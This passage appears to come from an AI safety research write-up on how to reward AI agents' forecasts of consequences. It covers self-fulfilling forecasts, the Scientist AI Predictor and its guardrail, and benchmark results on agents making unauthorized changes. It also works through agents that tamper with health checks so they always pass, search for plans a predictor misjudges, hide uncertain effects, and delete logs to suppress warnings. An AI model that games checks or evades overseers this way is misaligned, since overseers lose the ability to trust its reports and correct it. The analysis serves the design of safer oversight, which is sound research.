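The amount of influence that enters the reward also depends on how training uses the outcomes. After a forecast of $c$, the expected Brier reward changes with the forecast at a rate of

$$2\,(f(c)-c)+f'(c)\,(2c-1).$$

The first term pulls the forecast toward the true chance $f(c)$. The second rewards the forecaster for changing that chance. Reinforcement learning includes both terms when it scores each forecast by the outcome that follows it. If developers instead record the outcomes and then train the forecaster to predict them as fixed data, only the first term remains.

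Perdomo and three coauthors studied this kind of training in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, with that data held fixed. The 2025 survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* describes this as calibration to the outcomes that the predictions induce. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

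Repeated retraining can find a forecast that stays accurate after it influences the outcome. Suppose the forecaster initially gives every migration a 100% chance of success, and the forecast's influence makes 80% of them succeed. Training on those records moves the forecast to 80%, after which 70% succeed. The next forecasts are 70%, 65% and 62.5%, gradually approaching 60%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data don't change too much in response to the model. Otherwise it can fail. In Boeken's epidemic example, a forecast of 80% leads to an intervention and a 25% chance of the event. Retraining then gives a forecast of 25%, which leads to no intervention and an 80% chance, so the forecasts keep alternating between 80% and 25%.

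Conditional forecasts can prevent this. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and every response has some chance of occurring, one round of retraining on enough data gives the correct forecast. In the epidemic example, the forecaster would learn to forecast 80% without an intervention and 25% with one, provided its records include both cases.

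When several accurate forecasts exist, retraining doesn't choose between them by their scores. In the bank example, the system's forecast drifts to 10% or 90% depending on whether it starts below or above 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues regard this as potentially safer, because the system doesn't choose between accurate forecasts in pursuit of a goal. But an unlucky starting point could still lead to a run on the bank.

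Oesterheld and colleagues find similar results for other arrangements. In their model of a prediction market, the price is close to a fixed point if each trader has a small share of the market, because no trader can then influence the outcome much.

Developers can accidentally reintroduce the incentive when they choose which trained model to use. Suppose they try several versions on real migrations and keep the one with the best average Brier reward. In the case with the stronger influence, they would choose a version that always forecasts 100% over an honest one, even though they trained no version to influence anything.

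### The Scientist AI Predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building a whole system around this separation. Their Scientist AI Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. It can predict what agents will do and what their actions will cause, but its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

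The training data record direct measurements as facts, but record most text only as claims that someone made. For example, if someone writes that they don't want to be fired, the sentence is treated as evidence about that person. This is intended to teach the Predictor to explain such goals without adopting them.

The Predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities you get by starting with many hypotheses about the world and weighting each by how well it explains the data. The dataset stays fixed during training. Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor according to what happens when people use them, so they can't choose a version by its results on real migrations. They may add later outcomes to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

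The Predictor can still take its own influence into account. It treats the release of a forecast as an action and can estimate, for example, the chance of a bank run if the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10%. A separate program, the scaffold, uses these estimates to look for a forecast that will remain accurate after publication. If there are several, the scaffold's choice between them still affects the world, but it follows explicit rules that people set and can inspect. In the bank example, it could choose 10% because that forecast leads to the fewest runs.

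If no forecast would be accurate once published, the scaffold can choose the one with the smallest error. In Boeken's epidemic example, the best forecast in whole percentages is 51%, but people intervene after seeing it and the true chance is then 25%. That forecast is still 26 percentage points too high, so the scaffold would do better to publish a separate forecast for each way people might respond.

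The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much doing so would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding the answer. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't.) If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. Doubling a small risk increases the log-odds by about 0.7, whether the risk rises from 1% to 2% or from 0.01% to 0.02%. The comparison assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which might be false if postponing a migration leaves a known security hole open.

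### The safety argument and its assumptions

A Predictor that exactly matched the posterior would have no preferences about outcomes, but real training only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount even with the guardrail. They prove that

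$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

When randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by their distance from the posterior, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in a group. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at most one in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is at most 100, the probability of a dangerous result is at most one in 10,000.

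The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They also argue that training wouldn't favor such a pattern of errors, because training never rewards the resulting harm.

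They note that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative. The figure may be very misleading for a neural network, because its errors on similar questions tend to occur together. A Predictor that had wrongly learned to treat a gentle tone as a sign of safety could misjudge all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. Training might make such mistakes more common if the misleading rule fits most of the data. This can happen without anyone rewarding the harm. In practice, neither $C_{\text{bad}}$ nor $R_{\text{shell}}$ can be calculated directly.

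Bengio and colleagues also try to state mathematically what it means for training to ignore consequences. They require training to treat possible futures alike if the Predictor's starting assumptions don't distinguish them. In one example, a number moves left or right in steps, and the Predictor's forecasts partly determine the direction. A Predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't steer the number toward +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally toward −5. But it could steer the number toward zero, so the condition doesn't rule out every kind of steering.

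Much of the proposal still has to be built and tested. Bengio and colleagues specify what the process that separates facts from claims must achieve, but don't give an algorithm for it. They exclude harm from deliberate misuse, from interactions between several Predictors, and from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They also assume that many individually acceptable releases won't add up to an unacceptable risk. And they don't fully rule out a hidden process inside the network that pursues a goal without expressing it in any statement that people can check.

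### A separate predictor or a forecasting agent

When an overseer decides whether to approve the migration, the proposal suggests that one agent propose it and a separate Predictor forecast its consequences. The Predictor gains nothing if the migration is approved or if it fails as predicted, whereas an agent that forecasts for itself has a stake in both. Training that agent's forecasts on past records doesn't fully solve this, because the same network also learns from the task reward. If optimistic forecasts win approval, task training can make the forecasts more optimistic even without a forecast reward for optimism.

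However, like any outside forecaster given only the agent's plan and log, the Predictor can miss a danger that the agent noticed but never wrote down. This can happen even when its forecasts are well calibrated for similar plans.

The agent can also search for plans that the Predictor misjudges. Suppose it prepares 100 equally risky versions of a migration, and the Predictor's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the agent submits the version with the most favorable forecast, that forecast will overstate the chance of success by about 12.5 points on average. Training on approved and successful migrations could teach the agent which kinds of plan get favorable forecasts, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Bengio and colleagues leave queries designed to fool the Predictor outside their safety argument. The overseer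 could limit how many versions the agent submits and hide the forecasts from it, but an agent trained on the overseer's approvals would still learn something about the Predictor's mistakes.

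## Omitted effects, faulty records and late outcomes

A forecaster can answer every question honestly and still leave the overseer unaware of the most important effect. A scoring rule rewards accuracy only on the questions asked, so leaving out other effects doesn't lower an agent's score. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, gives the example of a database migration that is valid and matches the user's request, but silently drops a foreign-key constraint (a rule that keeps references between tables valid). Other services depend on the constraint, so the harm appears one or two steps later. If the overseer asks only whether every service will pass its health check after an hour, an agent that knows about the dropped constraint can forecast 95% without mentioning it. If the services all pass, the agent earns nearly the full Brier reward.

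### What a forecast of success leaves out

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents complete a task but also make changes the user didn't authorize. Its benchmark, SABench, contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of authorized changes, and a program compares the agent's changes with that list. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the eleven language models sent the reply but also commented, without being asked, on an internal ticket about the same problem.

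Across 2,211 runs, the agents achieved the goal 89.2% of the time and made an unauthorized change 15.2% of the time. Among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. An overseer who used a perfect forecast of success to block every run that was going to fail would therefore have reduced the share of runs with unauthorized changes only from 15.2% to 12.8%.

Part of this result comes from how SABench scores ambiguous requests. If a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, and Alice has sent two, the agent is supposed to ask which one. SABench counts any change before that question as unauthorized, but counts the goal as achieved whatever the agent does. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, unauthorized changes occurred in 8.4% of all runs and 4.1% of successful ones. A forecast of success would be more informative about unauthorized changes on these tasks,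 but 60 of the 145 runs with such changes were successful.

The overseer could also ask how likely the agent is to change anything without authorization. This question covers many kinds of side effect, and the overseer can settle it from the log of the agent's actions. But someone has to decide in advance what the user has authorized, which isn't always clear. When three people judged 106 possible changes, they reached no clear majority on 28 of them. Authorized changes can also do harm. For example, dropping the constraint might do harm even if the user had approved the whole migration script.

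Another option is to tell the agent to list its intended changes before it acts. On 115 of the SABench tasks, this instruction lowered the share of runs with unauthorized changes from 18.3% to 13.0% for GPT-5.4, from 25.2% to 20.0% for Kimi K2.5, and from 24.3% to 13.0% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Only the reduction for Qwen 3.5 Plus was statistically significant. Nobody scored the lists, so the agents had no incentive to make them complete.

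### Where the questions come from

The agent shouldn't choose which effects to forecast, because it can then get a higher reward by leaving out uncertain ones. If the overseer averages the Brier rewards, an effect with an 80% chance earns an expected 0.84 and a trivial certainty earns 1, so the agent does best by forecasting only trivial certainties. If the overseer instead subtracts a penalty for each error, the agent does best by forecasting nothing uncertain.

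A fixed list of questions prevents this because the agent has to answer every one. It also lets the overseer compare the agent's answers across hundreds of migrations. But the list covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. For example, the overseer will probably add the question about foreign-key constraints only after a migration has dropped one.

A second model could write questions for each proposed action. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, show how such questions might be produced, although they use one model throughout. Before each action that would change something, the model states what the action should achieve, then lists specific possible errors in the action and ties each to a piece of the code. It looks for evidence only after making this list, using commands that change nothing, and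 withholds the action if it confirms any of the possible errors.

They keep the second and third steps apart because a model that raises and checks doubts together tends to raise only doubts that look easy to resolve. They also argue that looking for supporting evidence isn't enough. An agent splitting a dinner bill might confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest canceled. On the harder tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, their method succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the best method that looked for supporting evidence.

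The method doesn't produce probabilities. If a suspicion depends on what happens after the action, the model marks it as deferred and goes ahead. These deferred suspicions would make good forecasts of consequences, because the model has already described each possible failure and the overseer can later check whether it happened.

However, a second model may not know which questions matter. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected real programming sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had decided on its own, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. They gave other models the record up to the objection and asked them to find the decision the user should have checked. The best of eight models scored about 0.52 out of 1. Those models could read what the agent had already done, whereas a model writing questions for an overseer would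 have to predict it.

The overseer could instead ask an open question, such as "What will go wrong?", and score the answer afterwards. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained language models this way on questions about world events. The model gives one answer and the probability that it is right. Its reward, the same one Damani and colleagues used, is 1 point for a correct answer, minus a Brier penalty. Another language model decides whether the answer matches the outcome, and its decisions were at least 95% accurate in manual checks.

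If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $p$, its expected score is $p^2$. This rewards naming the most likely answer, which may not be the most important one. Suppose a migration has a 30% chance of making web pages slow and a 1% chance of destroying customer records. The model's expected score is 0.09 if it names slow pages and 0.0001 if it names lost records.

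The overseer could let the agent list several effects and add up the scores. The agent would then gain by disclosing every possible harm, since each adds a little to its expected reward. But it would also gain by listing trivial effects that are certain to happen, which earn 1 each, so the overseer would have to decide which effects count. An agent that carries out the migration would also have a reason to cause the harms it listed, since raising the chance of slow pages from 30% to 100% raises its expected score from 0.09 to 1. To remove that incentive, the overseer would need to penalize each listed harm by at least 2 when it happens, twice the penalty that the ordinary Brier reward requires.

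When software can record every change, the overseer can score omissions directly. In *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model controls one character in a simulated world and submits an action with a prediction of everything that will change before its next turn. The score, called F1, combines the share of predicted changes that occurred with the share of actual changes that the model predicted, so omitting a change lowers the score. The best model scored 0.589 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.225 when predicting 48 time units ahead.

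Comparing the database before and after the migration would similarly reveal a dropped constraint, even if no one had asked about it. But F1 gives a lost table and an updated timestamp the same weight. The agent also has no way to report a 1% risk, because listing such an unlikely change would almost always count as a false prediction.

### The record and the world

Even when the overseer asks the right question, the agent's reward depends on the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an automated system wrote 1,499 questions about world events and later looked up the answers. An expert checked 100 of them and found two wrong yes-or-no answers and two questions the system should have canceled.

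Suppose 2% of an overseer's records, chosen at random, are wrong about whether an event happened. An event with an 80% chance then appears in 78.8% of the records, so the errors hardly matter. But a disaster with a 0.1% chance appears in 2.1% of them, and one with a 0.001% chance appears in 2.0%. An agent trained on these records would learn to give nearly the same forecast for both disasters, though the first is a hundred times as likely. The overseer could correct for a known error rate, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in estimating that rate would be as large as the first disaster's probability.

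Errors that the agent can cause are more dangerous than random errors, which it cannot exploit. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an AI system that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The system might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same in both cases, so the prediction gets the same score.

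Asking the system whether the diamond will still be there doesn't necessarily help. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares a system that learns to report what a person would conclude from the predicted picture with one that learns to report what it predicts will really happen. The two give the same answer unless the picture is misleading, so they earn the same reward if the overseer can't recognize misleading pictures during training.

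The problem becomes serious when someone uses the predictions to choose actions. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that always choosing the action whose predicted picture shows the happiest people could lead to a world where people look happy on camera but aren't.

A migration agent may itself be able to make the monitoring system's report misleading. Suppose the overseer gives the Brier reward at weight 1, plus a task reward of 1 if the monitoring system reports that every service passed. An agent that does the job properly, with an 80% chance of success, and forecasts 80% expects $0.8+0.84=1.64$. An agent that changes the health checks so that they always pass can forecast 100% and receive 2. Its forecast of the report is accurate, so the Brier reward doesn't penalize the tampering. The task reward, which elsewhere keeps an agent from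 failing on purpose, here raises what the agent gains by tampering from 0.16 to 0.36.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. It provides four text datasets for testing detection methods. Each includes trusted examples, in which overseers understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering, and untrusted examples, in which tampering sometimes occurs. The detector must use the trusted examples to determine which good results in the untrusted ones are real.

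Keeping the agent away from the measurements is safer. *BenchShield* (2026) examines tests of AI agents in which an honest run and a dishonest one earned the same reward. In one, an agent could match duplicate records by analyzing the data or by copying leaked answers. *BenchShield* recommends a strict boundary between the files that an agent controls and the process that computes its result. Forbidding a particular trick, such as using a setting to turn off a proof checker, leaves other ways to do the same thing. For the migration, the health checks should therefore run from an account that the agent can't access.

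The overseer can also investigate a random sample of migrations by hand. If it investigates 5% of them and always detects tampering, the penalty must exceed 7.2 to outweigh the average gain of 0.36. The overseer could also ask for the probability that a full investigation would find every service working, and score that forecast only when an investigation takes place. This gives the agent a reason to predict what an investigation would find, which is closer to the truth than the monitoring system's report.

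### Rare, severe harms

The harms that overseers worry about most may be too rare for scoring to teach an agent much about them. Suppose the true chance that a migration destroys customer records is 0.1%. The table shows how much expected reward an agent loses by giving each forecast instead of the true chance.

| Forecast | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000100 | infinite |
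| 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% (true chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25% | 0.00000225 | 0.0006 |

When the true risk is 0.1%, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above a forecast of 0.25%, while the logarithmic score ranks it below. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, uses this example to argue that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. In Jewson's view, calling a disaster impossible is a much worse mistake than overstating a small risk by a factor of 2.5. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, suggest that the logarithmic score may be the right choice when overconfidence could lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may be suitable when overconfidence is less dangerous.

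*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) likewise recommends the logarithmic score for telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones. But the score's advantage over the Brier reward is smaller than it looks in the table. For the forecast of 0.01%, the logarithmic loss is about 1,700 times the Brier loss, but the logarithmic score also varies far more from one migration to the next. The overseer would need about 11,000 migrations with the logarithmic score, or 20,000 with the Brier reward, for the true forecast's average advantage to reach two standard errors. Customer records would be lost about 11 times in the first case and 20 times in the second.

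Serafini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about earthquakes. They compared a forecast of 0.1% with one a third as large, using 10,000 outcomes. Under either rule, the data clearly favored the higher forecast only if more than 12 earthquakes occurred. If the true chance is 0.1%, 10 earthquakes are expected, and more than 12 occur only about a fifth of the time.

Training has the same difficulty. There is a 37% chance that no migration in a batch of 1,000 destroys any records, and in such a batch a forecast of zero scores best under both rules. When a loss does occur, the logarithmic score gives one very large penalty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that different proper rules can teach a model different things when data is limited and training compares forecasts within a group, as GRPO does. A minimum forecast, such as one in 100,000, would keep the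 penalties finite, but the logarithmic score could still lead the agent to avoid difficult tasks.

Asking about warning signs that occur more often would help more. Suppose 5% of migrations leave the backup unusable, and the agent forecasts 0.5%. This is also a tenfold understatement, but the overseer could detect it with the logarithmic score after about 210 migrations. The overseer could then estimate separately how often an unusable backup leads to lost records, perhaps by deliberately breaking backups on copies of the system. This method works only for disasters with known warning signs.

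### Forecasting the next forecast

Some effects take months to appear. A forgotten billing job, for example, might send out wrong invoices only at the end of the quarter. The overseer could wait for the outcome and then reward the original forecast. Ye and colleagues show that one eventual outcome can properly score forecasts made on several earlier dates. But waiting delays every reward until the outcome is known, and an agent may care only about rewards that arrive soon.

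Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal that the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in April 2026, describes a risk of grading forecasts before their outcomes are known. Suppose developers train a model on real outcomes for forecasts of up to a month, but have another model grade longer forecasts as soon as they are made. The forecasting model may learn to make its long forecasts impressive instead of accurate, even if it could have predicted the events well.

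Arun suggests replacing the long forecast with a chain of short ones. On January 1, the overseer asks the agent what it will forecast on February 1 about its March 1 forecast of whether the invoices will be wrong. On February 1, it asks what the agent will forecast on March 1. On March 1, it asks about the invoices themselves, and on April 1 it finds out. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the three forecasts and $Y$ is the outcome, the rewards are

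$$1-(c_1-c_2)^2,\qquad 1-(c_2-c_3)^2,\qquad 1-(c_3-Y)^2.$$

Each reward arrives a month after its forecast. The argument for honesty works backward from the last forecast, in March. That forecast earns an ordinary Brier reward, so the agent does best by reporting the probability it believes at the time. The February forecast earns the most when it equals the average March forecast the agent expects, and the January forecast depends on February's in the same way.

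For an agent that expects to forecast honestly later, this average equals its current belief. Suppose on January 1 the agent thinks there is a 20% chance of wrong invoices and a 25% chance that a January review will find a problem. If the review finds one, the forecast will rise to 65%. Otherwise it will fall to 5%. The average is $0.25\times0.65+0.75\times0.05=0.2$, so the agent should say 20%. If the agent can foresee a mistake in its later forecasts, it should expect its later self to notice and correct the mistake, provided the later self is at least as capable.

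The method resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that adjusts each estimate toward the next one. Its update rule is

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,].$$

Here $V(s)$ is the current estimate, $V(s')$ is the next one, $r$ is any reward received in between, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The invoice example has no intermediate reward from the real outcome and no discounting, so $r=0$ and $\gamma=1$. If the January forecast was 20%, the February forecast is 65%, and $\alpha=0.1$, the estimate moves to 24.5%. Temporal-difference learning uses these adjustments to teach a system to predict. Arun mainly wants a model that already predicts well to have a reason to do its best. This might work before any training if the model understands the arrangement and believes it.

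### How a bias builds up

Errors can accumulate along the chain. Suppose the agent slightly prefers high forecasts, as if it received a bonus of 0.1 times the stated probability. If it expects the next forecast to average $m$, it chooses $c$ to maximize $-(c-m)^2+0.1c$, which gives $c=m+0.05$. Each forecast is therefore 5 percentage points above the one it predicts. The table shows the result when the true chance is 20% and no news arrives.

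| Forecast | Honest | Brier reward, with bias | Logarithmic score, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 20% | 25% | 21.7% |
| February | 20% | 30% | 23.5% |
| January | 20% | 35% | 25.4% |

Arun notes that such a bias grows linearly under the Brier reward and exponentially under the logarithmic score. Exponential growth distorts small forecasts less. Over twelve steps, a true chance of 0.1% would become about 60% under the Brier reward and 0.35% under the logarithmic score.

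The bias accumulates only if the agent factors the next forecast's bias into each forecast. If the agent is just bad at predicting invoices, that error enters once, at the end of the chain. Training should also reduce an accumulating bias, because every biased forecast misses the next one. An overseer could look for the same pattern without waiting for the final outcome. These biased forecasts fall by an average of 5 points a month, whereas honest forecasts move up and down with the news but have no average trend. With as much news as in the invoice example, the trend would reach two standard errors after about 110 chains.

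### Limits of the chain

Arun says that the last forecast must be scored against a real outcome, because otherwise the agent could make arbitrary forecasts that agree with each other. Developers must also control the reward until then. If the question is whether AI systems will take over, the agent might predict whatever it expects those systems to reward. Measurement tampering and self-fulfilling forecasts also remain dangers. The method becomes less reliable if developers train another AI system to produce favorable forecasts, because that system could learn to tamper with the measurements.

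The problem becomes much harder if the agent acts between forecasts. In the invoice example, the honest January forecast scores 0.9325 on average, because the February forecast will move to 65% or 5%. If the agent deletes the logs that the review needs, the February forecast stays at 20% and the January forecast scores 1. The agent thus gains 0.0675 on average by destroying a possible warning. This makes the final forecast worse, but that may not deter the agent, since the method is meant for agents that optimize only near-term rewards. Arun suggests using the AI only for forecasting, but acknowledges that this could severely limit its usefulness when the gaps between forecasts are long.

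### Scoring against a substitute

The overseer could avoid waiting altogether by comparing the forecast with an estimate that is available immediately. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, developed this idea for questions such as whether people will have traveled to Mars by 2030, since few forecasters would wait that long to be paid. Their version of the Brier reward is

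$$1-(c-\hat\theta)^2,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the substitute estimate, or proxy. They prove that this rule is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true chance on average. It can be wrong every time, as long as its errors cancel out. The real outcome is itself an unbiased proxy, because an event with a 20% chance gives a 1 one-fifth of the time and a 0 otherwise. In recursive forecasting, the next forecast serves as the proxy.

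Witkowski and colleagues built their proxy by averaging other people's forecasts and pushing the average toward 0 or 1, so that 70% became about 84%. They tested it on 5,728 forecasts by 426 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The proxy scores predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores based on real outcomes did. The experiment tested how well the method ranks forecasters, but not whether it makes them honest. They acknowledge that such a proxy will be slightly biased in practice, and that forecasters could earn high scores by agreeing on false answers.

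The greater difficulty for an overseer, as with scoring against a world model, is that the agent loses reward for using knowledge that only it has. If the proxy's probability of wrong invoices is 5%, but the agent has found the billing job and believes the chance is 40%, an honest forecast earns about 0.88 and a forecast of 5% earns 1. The overseer could make this reward provisional and correct it once the invoices go out, but an agent that cares only about immediate rewards would ignore the correction.
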